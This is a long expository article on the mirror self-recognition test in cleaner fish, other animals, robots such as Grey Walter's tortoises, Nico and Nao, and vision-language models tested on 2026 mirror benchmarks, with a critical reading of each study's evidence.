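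The researchers then injected a brown mark, one millimetre by two, that looked like a parasite under the throat skin of four fish. A wrasse cannot touch its own throat, but many fish scrape themselves against sand or rock to remove an irritant. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in total, when they had the brown mark and could see the mirror. None did so with a transparent mark, or with the brown mark while a sheet covered the mirror. The team had marked four other fish on the head but did not count their scraping as evidence, because three of them had scraped their faces before getting the coloured mark.

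Kohda and his co-authors concluded that the wrasse had passed the test but that this did not make them self-aware. On their interpretation, the fish treats the reflection as part of its own body but has no further idea of itself. They also argued that the same result in the same test cannot mean self-awareness in one species and something less in another. If both points are right, a pass does not show self-awareness in chimpanzees either.

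Gallup denied that the fish had passed. He told National Geographic that a wrasse would naturally stare at what looked like a parasite on another fish, and that it might scrape its own throat to alert that fish. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* he described wrasse as having a "hardwired preoccupation" with such blemishes. Povinelli had proposed a very similar explanation for chimpanzees. Gallup can accept this explanation for fish and reject it for apes only if apes do something it cannot explain. They arguably do, since chimpanzees examine their bodies in many ways, whereas the wrasse had a single stereotyped response that fish also use away from mirrors. De Waal added that an injected mark probably irritates the skin, so the fish had taken an easier version of the test, in which the animal can feel the mark.

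In *Self-Recognition in Animals* (2020), Gallup and Anderson found the evidence convincing only for humans and some great apes. They wanted positive results from repeated studies, ideally in different laboratories, with a reasonable number of animals passing and further controls. In 2022, the researchers who had tested wrasse responded with new experimenters, new fish and experiments that addressed most of the objections.

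| Objection | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few unusual fish pass | Standard brown mark on 14 new fish | All 14 scraped their throats with the mirror, none without it |
| Feeling a mark while seeing one is enough | Blue and green marks, injected in the same way, on six of these fish | No scraping |
| The standard mark itches | A deeper injection in six other fish | They scraped about equally often with and without the mirror |
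| The fish is signalling to another fish | Six marked fish that had already passed, each facing another marked fish through glass | No scraping in two hours |
| The fish has merely got used to a rival in one place | The mirror moved to the other end of the tank, with six fish | No renewed aggression |
| Fish with no experience of mirrors would scrape too | Nine marked fish seeing a mirror for the first time | Five scraped within two hours, but less often than experienced fish |

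The experiment with two fish on either side of a glass partition is the strongest evidence against Gallup's explanation. If scraping were a signal, a wrasse should also scrape when it sees a real neighbour with a parasite on its throat. The results with blue and green marks are more ambiguous. They are evidence against the explanation that the fish scrape because they feel the mark, since these fish had the same injection and could see a spot, but they also fit Gallup's suspicion that the response is specific to parasites.

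Gallup's chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors had ignored their marks, but most of the wrasse with no such experience did not, and the researchers admitted that this result could count for or against self-recognition. A 2025 study, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, argues that it counts for self-recognition. The fish were marked before they first saw a mirror, and according to the University of Texas Marine Science Institute's *Self-Aware Cleaner Fish* they were scraping within an hour of seeing one. The researchers argue that association would take longer to learn, so the fish must already have been self-aware. But an existing reaction to the sight of a parasite would also be fast, so speed alone does not show which explanation is right. After several days with the mirror, some fish picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them in front of the glass and followed the reflection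 as the food fell. They seem to have been exploring how the mirror works, which a reaction to parasites would not explain.

Photographs are a better test of mechanism because a still image gives the fish no movement to match. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) showed each of ten wrasse pictures of itself and of strangers. Before they had seen a mirror, the fish attacked both about equally, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After they had passed the mark test, they attacked the stranger 20 times on average and their own picture 1.4 times. In composite pictures, the fish mostly left their own face alone when it was on a stranger's body, but attacked a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

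A fish that has lived beside a mirror may just be used to the face it sees there. The researchers therefore compared how wrasses reacted to pictures of their own face and of a familiar neighbour's. The eight fish attacked the neighbour's picture about nine times and their own only 1.5 times, but their own face may still have been the more familiar of the two. Familiarity doesn't explain the last experiment well. In it, fish saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, and six out of eight scraped their own throats. None did so on seeing a marked picture of a familiar fish. However, the numbers are small, one fish did most of the scraping, and three of the six that passed did so with a rate of one scrape an hour.

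These results count against movement matching as the whole explanation. Kohda's team suggests that matching first teaches the fish which face is its own, and that the fish then keeps a mental image of that face. In a further study, wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked photographs of fish 10% larger than themselves as well as 10% smaller. After seeing one, they stopped confronting the larger fish. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, infer that the wrasse had formed a mental image of their own bodies. Using that image to choose opponents goes beyond the mirror task, so it comes fairly close to a minimal self-concept.

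In 2019 Kohda's group denied that the fish were self-aware, but by 2023 it credited them with private self-awareness, on the grounds that a mental image of one's face is a mental state. This does not follow, because a fish can have a mental image without being aware that it has one. The experiments also all come from one research group in Osaka, so they still need to be replicated in other laboratories.

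De Waal doubts that the question needs a yes-or-no answer. He compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer, and he placed the wrasse of the 2019 study at about the level of monkeys. Animals that fail the mark test often still treat their reflection differently from a stranger. Female capuchins, for instance, made about 38 times more eye contact with their own reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey. De Waal also says that every animal needs a self-concept, since a monkey must know whether a branch will bear its weight. He is using the term much more broadly than Gallup does. If every animal has a self-concept in this sense, animals that fail the mark test have one as well as those that pass.

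### Why a failure proves little

The wrasse also show how easily the test could miss a capacity. If the researchers had used only blue or green marks, all their fish would have failed. Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, argue more generally that although passing can be evidence of self-recognition, failing is poor evidence that an animal lacks it.

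An animal may fail the mirror test because the mark does not interest it. This explanation is less convincing for marmosets, which did not use the mirror to explore the mark even when researchers used chocolate paste instead of odourless dye. Other animals, perhaps including gorillas, may avoid eye contact with their reflection and so never find the mark.

Dogs may fail the mirror test because it relies on sight rather than smell. In a smell-based version that the dog researcher Alexandra Horowitz published in 2017, dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it carried a foreign scent. The added scent by itself interested them less, so novelty does not explain the result. Horowitz treated the added scent as the equivalent of a mark, but the comparison is loose because a dog does not have to find anything on its own body. Dogs might also investigate any very familiar smell that had changed.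 The experiment supports at most self-recognition by scent, which a mirror test could not have detected.

The clearest false negatives come from human children. Broesch and colleagues tested children outside the Western countries where most earlier studies were done. A news report quoted by Mind Matters (2023) says that many failed at 24 months, and that in some countries children were still failing at six. Nobody seriously thinks that a six-year-old who talks about herself and remembers last week has no concept of herself. She may simply think she isn't supposed to remove a mark that an adult has put on her face.

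## Robots built to recognise themselves in a mirror

Twenty years before Gallup's experiment, the British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described a machine whose behaviour in front of a mirror looked like self-recognition. Around 1948 he had built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which people called tortoises because of their shape. Walter wanted to find out how simple a mechanism could produce lifelike behaviour. Each tortoise had two valves (vacuum tubes) that stood in for nerve cells, two motors, and a photocell that turned with the front wheel.

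In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden describes the rules that controlled the tortoise's motors. In the dark, the tortoise moved at half speed while its steering turned continually, so the photocell scanned the room. Moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards the source at full speed. Very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, so the tortoise swerved away.

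Each tortoise also carried a small lamp, which Walter had fitted to show onlookers what the circuit was doing. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, explains the wiring. The relay that stopped the steering also short-circuited the lamp, so the lamp was lit while the tortoise searched and went out when it found a light. A mirror turned this into a loop:

1. Light from the lamp bounces off the mirror into the photocell.
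2. The relay closes, which stops the steering and puts out the lamp.
3. With the lamp out, there is no reflection, so the relay opens.
4. The lamp comes back on and the cycle repeats.

Walter wrote that the tortoise lingered before a mirror, "flickering, twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus". He suggested that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". He later argued that the machine danced this way only when responding to its own reflection, so the dance could formally count as a sign of self-recognition.

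Walter himself reported, however, that a white surface had the same effect as a mirror. The circuit registered nothing about the tortoise except its lamp. The dance is also poorly documented. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, a page on the history of these machines, argues that the best-known photograph probably shows Elsie driving towards the reflection of a candle on its own back, then bumping into the glass. The page also reports hearsay from 2009 that a laboratory with replica tortoises could not reproduce the dance satisfactorily.

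Walter's more lasting idea was that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's own effect on the environment, and later roboticists turned this idea into a calculation.

### Nico compares three hypotheses

Nico was a humanoid robot at Yale University with a head and one arm, built to the proportions of a one-year-old child. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, programmed it to compare what its camera saw with what its motors were doing. For each thing in view, the program weighed three hypotheses:

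- **Object:** it moves rarely and at random.
- **Self:** it usually moves when Nico's motors are running and seldom moves when they are not.
- **Another agent:** it moves when its own "motors" are running, but Nico cannot observe those and has to infer their state from the motion.

The program updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each current probability by the chance of the latest observation if that hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to one.

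Here is an example with invented numbers. Nico sees an unfamiliar shape and starts with a probability of one third for each hypothesis. It then commands its arm to move. The chance of seeing the shape move is 0.9 if it is Nico, 0.3 if it is another agent and 0.05 if it is an object. The shape moves, so the probability of "self" becomes:

(⅓ × 0.9) ÷ (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.05) = 0.72

The probability of "another agent" falls to 0.24 and that of "object" to 0.04. If the shape also moves after a second command, "self" rises to about 0.90. If it stays still, "self" drops to 0.26 and "another agent" becomes the most likely answer, at 0.60.

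The real program also used the moments when Nico's motors were idle. A person who never stops moving will move after every command, but will also move while the motors are idle, which Nico is unlikely to do.

Nico learned the probabilities it needed by watching its own arm without a mirror for four minutes, as the arm moved to a random position about every five seconds. The researchers had set every probability to 0.5, so the program did not at first assume that running the motors makes the arm move. By the end, the probability of seeing motion was about 0.73 when the motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. The probability of random motion in an object was 0.02.

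The researchers then stopped the learning and gave Nico a mirror, and Nico classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It also watched Gold for two minutes while he sat checking his watch, drank water or juggled, and classified him as another agent. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and Nico classified both correctly every time. Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*.

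Gold and Scassellati acknowledged that this was not a complete mirror test. Nobody marked Nico, and it had not learned what it looked like, so it could not have noticed a mark. It put its real arm and the reflected arm in the same category, but did not represent one as an image of the other. The calculation would also classify a person as "self" if that person moved exactly when Nico did. The evidence from Nico is limited in much the same way as the evidence from the capuchin monkeys tested with live and delayed video.

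Because Nico's program recorded only whether something was moving, it would struggle to find its own reflection among several robots moving at once. *BrainCog* (2022) describes an experiment in which three identical robots moved their arms at random in front of a mirror. Each learned how the angle of its arm corresponded to the angle it saw, so it could predict how its reflection should move and choose the image that fitted best.

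### A Nao robot reaches for the mark

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, worked on the part of the test that the work on Nico left out. They divided the mark test into three steps, which were recognising the reflection, noticing the mark and reaching for it. They built a system for Nao, a small humanoid robot, and worked mostly on noticing the mark.

A neural network trained on 800 images of the robot's reflection used the angle of the robot's head to predict what its face should look like in the mirror. The program subtracted this prediction from the camera image, so a mark showed up as a large error.

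The network also predicted some unmarked parts of the face badly, such as the eyes, which varied a lot from image to image. When the program used only the raw error, many parts of the face looked like marks. It therefore took account of how much the error at each point normally varied, so that an error on a plain patch of cheek counted for more than an equal error at the eyes.

To teach the robot to reach, the researchers manually moved its arm and head into poses that brought its hand close to marks in different places. A second, much smaller network learned to turn the position of a mark in the image into five joint angles. In the final test, they stuck notes of various colours and sizes on the robot's face, and it reached for them. They repeated the training and the test on a second Nao with a very different face.

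| Step | How the robot did it | Learned or built in |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the reflection to be itself | The researchers assumed it | Built in |
| Knowing what its face should look like | A network trained on mirror images | Learned |
| Noticing the mark | A large difference from the predicted face | Built-in rule applied to a learned prediction |
| Responding to the mark | Detection triggers a reach | Built in |
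| Reaching for the right place | A network trained on arm poses | Learned, from poses the researchers set by hand |

The researchers measured how accurately the program located marks, but they reported the reaching only through examples, so it is unclear how often the robot missed. More seriously, the robot never had to work out whose face it was looking at. If it had faced a marked robot of the same model through clear glass, it would presumably still have reached for its own face. Kohda's group tested whether cleaner wrasse make this kind of error.

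Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged these shortcuts and drew useful suggestions for animal research from them. Reports of the mark test usually record whether a subject touched the mark but include little about how it got there. The researchers want to know whether infants and animals watch their hand in the mirror as they reach, correct a near miss by touch, or reach for the wrong side of the face. They also suggest using distorting mirrors, which should affect the reach if a subject is guiding its hand by the reflection.

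### Robots that use language

Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, describe a robot that turns its perceptions into symbols, talks to itself about them, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself. They present this as an alternative to matching movements directly with images.

In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020) base a robot design on evidence from psychology that people use inner speech to develop and maintain self-awareness. The design combines speech with perception and several kinds of memory. They also say that if the robot talks to itself aloud, people can follow its reasoning and judge how far to trust it.

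That is an advantage over Nico, whose conclusion is just a number. But a robot saying "that is me" adds no evidence of self-recognition beyond the process that led it to say so. Its program needs a rule that leads from a description of the reflection to that sentence. If the designers wrote that rule, then they, rather than the robot, did the most important part of the recognising.

Pipitone and Chella's robot uses language to reason about what it sees, whereas the robots in *The robot in the mirror* (Steels and Spranger, 2008) learned to link seeing with doing by talking to each other. Steels and Spranger wanted to know how a robot could form an image of its own body. Their robots played a game in which one asked another to perform an action, such as raising an arm. At first they had no words for actions and could not connect the sight of another robot's movement with their own motor commands.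 Over many rounds they developed a shared vocabulary and learned those connections in both directions.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects mostly treat self-recognition as a step towards controlling a body. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a robot that can find itself in scenes with people or identical robots by comparing what it sees with its sense of where its joints are. It then learns a three-dimensional model of the space its body occupies in each pose, and uses this model to reach for targets and plan movements that avoid collisions. This is a clear advance on Nico, which did nothing further with its "self" label. However, the model covers only the shape of the robot's body and does not represent the robot as an individual that lasts through time.

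Researchers at Columbia University use mirrors to train robots. According to Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately*, their robot face EMO made thousands of seemingly random expressions at its reflection and learned how its 26 facial motors moved its silicone skin. It later used this knowledge to match its lips to speech. Columbia Engineering reports that another of the university's robots learned a model of its own movement from a short video, an ability the team calls "Kinematic Self-Awareness". A model of how a robot's joints move is not enough to justify that term.

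Robots do not seem to learn to understand mirrors just by becoming good at handling objects. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five robot-control programs on the same manipulation tasks with and without mirrors in the scene. Many of the programs did worse with mirrors. Despite the title, the study tested whether the programs could cope with reflections, and no robot had to recognise itself.

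All the robots that recognised themselves in a mirror had been engineered to do so. Other researchers now give general-purpose models a body and a mirror to test whether they can recognise themselves without being designed for it.

### What the robots mean for the debate about animals

None of these robots completed the whole mark test unaided. Nico recognised its reflection but could not look for a mark, and the Nao reached for marks but had its self-recognition built in. *MirrorBench* (2026) criticises robot studies in general for simplifying the test or giving the robot a great deal of prior knowledge. Still, Nico and the Nao each had most of the abilities the other lacked. A robot could use its movements to find its reflection, learn from that reflection what its face looks like, detect anything unexpected on it and move a hand there. None of these studies combined all these steps in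 one machine, but there is no obvious reason why that would not work.

Such a robot would challenge Gallup's claim that an animal can recognise an image as itself only if it has a self-concept. The robot would have a category for things that move with its motors and a prediction of what its face looks like, but no knowledge of itself that it could use in other reasoning. Gallup would have to accept a very minimal definition of a self-concept or deny that the robot passes the test in the same way as a chimpanzee.

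He has good grounds for denying it. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), which describes another robot that learned in front of a mirror, quotes a critic's objection that programming a machine to show features of self-recognition does not mean it shares the underlying mechanism. The objection is correct, so the robots cannot show how chimpanzees pass. But the objection also weakens the mark test as evidence, as Epstein's pigeons did, because we cannot tell which mechanism a chimpanzee has just from seeing it touch the mark.

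Gallup would then have to rely more on how his chimpanzees used the mirror before he marked them. Nobody had designed or trained them to use it that way, whereas the Nao's builders had given it its only response to a mirror. The robots therefore do little to weaken his best evidence, but he expected other scientists to distrust that evidence.

The robots give more support to Robert Mitchell's view that matching felt movements to seen ones is enough for self-recognition. Gold and Scassellati concluded that self-recognition does not necessarily require social understanding, and that the mirror test may measure only how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. They also noted that Nico learned in minutes, whereas chimpanzees need days and children nearly two years. They suggested that animals take longer because they learn a more complicated model of their own movement.

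However, the robots do not show how an animal could learn to link a spot in the mirror to the same spot on its face, which Robert Mitchell's first theory leaves unexplained, because Hoffmann and colleagues had to supply that link by posing the robot's arm. They suspect that animals may need to feel and see a spot at the same time to learn the link, as the laser-trained rhesus monkeys did. Mitchell's second theory is more demanding and requires a full grasp of object permanence and an ability to treat one's own body parts as objects. The researchers left both abilities out of their design, hoping that a robot could manage without them. Because they supplied the link by hand, their robot's success does not show whether an animal could pass the test without those abilities.

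## Vision-language models with a simulated body and mirror

Researchers programmed Nico and the Nao specifically for mirror tasks. Nobody builds a general-purpose vision-language model to recognise itself, so its success would be more surprising, but also harder to interpret because its training data includes many examples of mirrors. In spring 2026, two research groups gave such models simulated bodies to control and simulated mirrors. In one study, the models failed almost completely unless the prompt mentioned the mirror, while in the other, the best models did well.

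### Reaching for a mark

*MirrorBench*, published in April 2026, follows Gallup's mark test fairly closely. A simulated figure with a mark on its body faces a mirror, and the model steers the figure's hand. At each step the model receives an image from a fixed camera and moves the hand in one of six directions. It succeeds if it brings the hand within a set distance of the mark, using at most ten more steps than the shortest route. The researchers tested 18 models, varying the bodies (four human, three robot), hands and marks.

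They ran the same scenes at four levels, which differ only in what the prompt reveals:

- **Level 0:** the prompt mentions the mirror and provides a template for reasoning through the task step by step.
- **Level 1:** the prompt mentions the mirror but provides no template.
- **Level 2:** the prompt does not mention the mirror.
- **Level 3:** the prompt mentions neither the mirror nor the fact that the mark is on the agent's own body.

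A success rate alone would hide how close a model came, so the researchers also calculated a final completion ratio:

1 − (d_T − d_th) ÷ (d_0 − d_th)

Here d_0 is the distance from hand to mark at the start, d_T is the distance at the end, and d_th is the distance that counts as a touch. If a touch counts at 5 cm and the hand starts 45 cm away, a hand that finishes 25 cm from the mark has covered half the distance needed for a touch and scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A hand that finishes where it started scores 0. A hand that finishes 85 cm away scores 1 − 80/40 = −1, so a negative score means that the hand ended further from the mark than it began.

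People who saw the same images and used the same controls succeeded every time. At Level 0, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in half its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44%. At Level 1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best with 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 9%. No model succeeded at Level 2. Over all four levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, 17.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 15.5%.

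Level 3 comes closest to the situation of Gallup's chimpanzees. These are the results for six of the 18 models, with random movement for comparison:

| Agent | Success rate | Steps that brought the hand nearer | Final completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.030 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0 | 52% | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 50% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 45% | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 28% | −1.02 |
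| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 1% | −2.25 |
| Random movement (overall score) | 0.015 | 49% | −0.09 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to succeed. Its success rate was 0.030, which is two successes if each level had 66 attempts, as the published rates suggest. Random movement succeeds about once in 66 attempts, so those two successes could easily be luck. The model's completion ratio is better evidence that it had some ability to navigate, since on average it covered a quarter of the distance to the goal, whereas random movement ended slightly further away than it started.

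The researchers designed the levels so that success at one would imply competence at the level below. The results do not fully support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its two successes at Level 3 and none at Level 2, and both it and GPT-4.1 had better averages over all the measures at Level 3. Perhaps the Level 2 prompt is confusing because it says the mark is on the model's own body when the mark seems to be on another's. The researchers treat a steady decline from level to level as a sign of stable, human-like reasoning, but a model that merely followed whatever the prompt spelled out would show the same decline.

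### Why some models do worse than random movement

Random moves mostly cancel out, so the hand stays near its starting point and the completion ratio stays near zero. An agent has to keep moving the hand the wrong way to score −1. The researchers think this happens when a model mistakes the reflection for the body it should touch. The marked figure appears to stand behind the mirror, so the model moves the hand towards the mirror and away from the real mark.

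Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit this explanation well. At Level 0, 67% of its steps brought the hand nearer to the mark, so it could steer. At Level 3, only 28% did, in the same scenes and with the same controls. A model that was moving without direction would have scored close to 49%, the rate for random movement. Claude was apparently steering towards something, most likely the reflected body.

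Some of the weakest models probably failed because they repeated a single move whatever the image showed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at Level 0 and LLaVA-1.5-7B at Levels 1 and 3 have identical results on every measure, to three decimal places, which two different models are unlikely to produce by misreading a mirror. If they did repeat one move, their scores don't measure their ability to interpret reflections.

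Most models also did worse with robot bodies than with human ones. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned mainly from pictures and text about people. At Level 0, however, both Gemini models succeeded more often with robot bodies.

Gallup's chimpanzees had spent about 80 hours in front of a mirror before he marked them. An attempt in *MirrorBench* lasts roughly 20 moves, which leaves little time to discover that the figure ahead moves whenever the agent does. The models had learned about mirrors in training, but this knowledge evidently helped them very little unless the prompt mentioned a mirror. Every scene also had a mirror, so we can't tell from the successes at Levels 0 and 1 how well a model would have done without one.

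### Finding out one's own colour

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, May 2026) included that control. In its benchmark, the agent is a simulated humanoid robot with a first-person view of the room. It cannot directly see the colour of its own body. The room contains three coloured cubes and a reflective surface with no label or frame, and the agent has to work out its own colour and go to the matching cube.

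At each step the model receives one image, its position and a short written record of what it has done. It can move forwards or backwards, turn 30 degrees to either side, or declare that it has finished. It also reports what colour it takes itself to be. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

The mirror is unlabelled, but the prompt hints that there is one by telling the agent to identify its colour "using mirror evidence". The task resembles Level 1 of *MirrorBench* in this respect.

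Ziliotto and colleagues tested eight models in five conditions:

| Condition | Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Mirror present | 0.905 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 0.714 |
| E2 | No mirror | 0.524 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.381 |
| E3 | Mirror present, but the prompt states a false body colour | 0.143 | GPT 5.1, 0.524 |
| E4 | Mirror present, with one to six other robots moving about | 0.667 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.714 |
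| E5 | Cluttered room with a partly blocked mirror; no cube to choose | 0.476 | GPT 5.1, 0.238 |

Each model had 21 episodes in each condition, seven from each of three random starting settings, so one episode shifts a score by almost five percentage points. E1 to E4 offer three cubes to choose from, so the chance level is one in three. E5 has no comparable figure, but a random pick from the ten possible colours would be right one time in ten.

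An agent can choose the right cube without using the mirror, so the researchers also recorded whether the mirror came into view before the decision, whether the agent ever named its own colour correctly, and whether it named a colour before the mirror came into view. They call the last of these confabulation, a confident claim made without supporting evidence.

### What Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores show

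With a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 19 of 21 episodes. Without one, it was right in 11, while guessing would give about seven. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 6% of the time, and Claude had the best no-mirror score of eight models, so luck is a reasonable explanation. The gap between 19 and 11 is harder to explain by luck, because a gap at least that large in either direction would occur only about 1.5% of the time if the mirror made no difference.

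The no-mirror score does mean that 0.905 overstates how often Claude used the mirror. Suppose that it reads its colour from the mirror in a share *m* of episodes, and in the rest does as well as it did without a mirror. Then:

0.905 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.524

This gives *m* = 0.80. If Claude guesses at the chance level of one in three in those other episodes, *m* is 0.86. Either way, it seems to have used the mirror in at least four out of five episodes. The calculation assumes that the no-mirror score reflects the same guessing as in E1, which nobody has checked.

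Claude's statements about itself are much weaker evidence than its choices. Without a mirror, it named a colour for itself in every episode, although it had no way to learn its colour. It named the right colour at some point in 16 of the 21 episodes, but it took about 92 steps to reach a decision and could have named several colours along the way. The prompt was partly responsible for these unsupported claims, because it still told the agent to use evidence from the mirror that had been removed, though it also said not to invent visual evidence.

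In the mirror condition, the published rates imply that there were 12 episodes in which Claude named a colour before the mirror came into view and then saw the mirror later. Its first answer was right in nine of them, while guessing among the three cube colours would give about four. Similarly, Gemma4 31B, a smaller Google model, chose the right cube in five of the six episodes in which it never had the mirror in view. The benchmark may register the mirror as visible later than the models can see it, which would mean that some of the "confabulations" were accurate reports. Or something else in the scene may reveal the colour, which could also explain Claude's above-chance score in E2. There are too few episodes to decide between these explanations or to rule out luck, but the pattern deserves a follow-up.

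In E3, the researchers replaced the first line of the standing instructions with a false statement, such as that the agent was a red robot when it was blue. Claude had the mirror in view in every episode but chose the right cube in only three, fewer than the seven expected from guessing. It started with a wrong colour in eight episodes and corrected itself in one of them. It seems to have relied on what it was told about its body over what it could see.

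Ziliotto and colleagues regard this as a failure to ground the answer in perception. That describes the behaviour fairly, but the cause is unclear. Developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so Claude might have interpreted the reflection correctly but given it less weight than its instructions. GPT 5.1 scored 0.524 both with and without the false statement, so the statement does not lower every model's score. Adding a false statement is a useful control that animal researchers cannot use, because they cannot tell a chimpanzee what colour its brow is.

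### The other models and the harder conditions

Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that weaker models often look at the mirror but cannot extract or use what it shows. Their clearest example is Ministral 3 14B, a small model from Mistral AI. In E1, it had the mirror in view in 18 episodes but chose the right cube in only two.

However, Ministral named its own colour correctly in 14 of the 21 episodes, twice as often as it would by guessing once among the cube colours. It declared itself finished in only three episodes, correctly in two of them, and ran out of steps in the other 18. The prompt allowed an agent to select a cube only from within one step of it, so Ministral may have had more trouble with walking and finishing than with the mirror. The result was similar with the false statement in E3, where Ministral finished six episodes and was right in five.

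Without a mirror, several models scored far below one in three because they often ended episodes without choosing a cube. Gemma4 31B finished only four of its 21 episodes. The prompt told agents to keep exploring when they were uncertain, so not choosing was arguably the right response, but it counted as a failure. GPT 5.1 chose a cube in every episode, usually when it had almost run out of steps. It chose correctly in four episodes and never named its true colour before deciding.

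In E4, the researchers added other robots to test whether an agent could identify its own reflection by watching which one moved when it did. Each condition had 21 episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 15, up from nine in E1, which was supposed to be easier. With so few episodes, a difference of that size could well be due to chance, so comparisons between scores this close are not very reliable.

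The success rate in E4 also does not show that an agent matched movements, as Nico did. None of the measures records whether it moved to test a reflection. Another robot may have the same colour, so an agent can pick the wrong reflection and still go to the right cube. Matching movements would be difficult anyway, because the model sees one image at a time and relies on its own brief notes to remember the previous one.

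Scores fell steeply in E5, which the researchers attribute to the obstructed mirror, but they also changed the task. In the E5 prompt, they told the agent to explore the room and observe the other robots, but never asked for its own colour. The only hint was a field labelled "identification" that every reply had to include. Most models failed by leaving themselves unidentified, and they may not have recognised that the task required their own colour. Claude gave its own colour correctly at the end of ten episodes. Testing the other models in the same room with a clear question could show whether they can do this too.

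### Why one benchmark finds so much more success

The scoring accounts for part of the difference. An agent that chooses cubes at random in the colour task succeeds a third of the time, whereas random movement in *MirrorBench* almost never reaches the mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests and scored 0.43 with the mirror in E1, against 0.09 at Level 1 of *MirrorBench*. Its nine correct choices in E1 are only two more than expected from guessing. If we correct for guessing as we did for Claude, it used the mirror in about 14% of episodes, which is fairly close to its 9% at Level 1.

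The tasks also differ in how much spatial reasoning they require. A colour looks the same in a mirror, so the agent needs only to read it from the reflection and find the matching cube. In *MirrorBench*, the model has to work out where a reflected mark lies on a real body, then choose a direction in space at every step, with few steps to spare. Hoffmann and colleagues had to teach the Nao robot a similar link between reflection and body by posing its arm. A model could therefore recognise itself in the mirror and still fail to bring the hand to the mark.

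The tasks also differ in how much control they give over the body. An agent in the colour task can walk up to the mirror, turn and look again, whereas in *MirrorBench* the camera is fixed and the model can move only a hand. The model therefore has fewer ways to discover that an image depends on its own movements, although in principle it could do so by moving the hand and watching its reflection.

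In E1, the colour benchmark's prompt always tells the agent to use a mirror, even if the agent has to find it, whereas the complete failures in *MirrorBench* occur at Level 2, where the model has to realise for itself that there is a mirror. Ziliotto and colleagues have no condition with a clear mirror that the prompt does not mention. Claude's score of 0.905 shows that it can use a mirror when told to, but leaves open whether following such an instruction counts as self-recognition.

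Finally, the best performers in the colour task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, were newer models that *MirrorBench* did not include. Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, while the Claude model in *MirrorBench* was the older Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect progress in the models. The two benchmarks date from April and May 2026, so their scores also don't show how models released later would do. Running the same current models on both would be the easiest way to find out how much the test design matters.

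### A robot with sensors but no mirror

A group in Madrid tried to study self-recognition in a multimodal model without a mirror. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash sensor readings from a real wheeled robot, including camera images, position, speed, acceleration and the distance to nearby obstacles. Although the title calls the robot LLM-driven, a separate navigation program drove it around a laboratory for three and a half minutes, and the model only interpreted the data.

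The prompt described the model as a new being and asked what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. The prompt used no technical words such as "sensor" and did not allow "unknown" as an answer. Each prompt also included a summary of the model's previous answers. A second copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the results from 0 to 5.

The model first called itself a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. It later described itself as a mobile indoor robot, and its identity score settled at around 4, averaging 3.27 over 657 observations. Its size estimates were off by 41% to 56% in every dimension, but they still averaged 3.14 out of 5 because the grading gave credit for plausible answers.

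The researchers then removed one source of information at a time. When the model lost access to its earlier answers, its scores fluctuated between 0 and 5. When it lost the camera, its average identity score fell to 1.66, and it often identified itself as an inspection drone. Dellibarda Varela's master's thesis on the same project, *Embodied Artificial Cognition* (2025), quotes an answer that explains this mistake. The model treated an upward acceleration of 10.2 metres per second squared as evidence that it was flying or jumping. An accelerometer at rest shows about 9.8, so the model had mostly mistaken the effect of gravity for lift.

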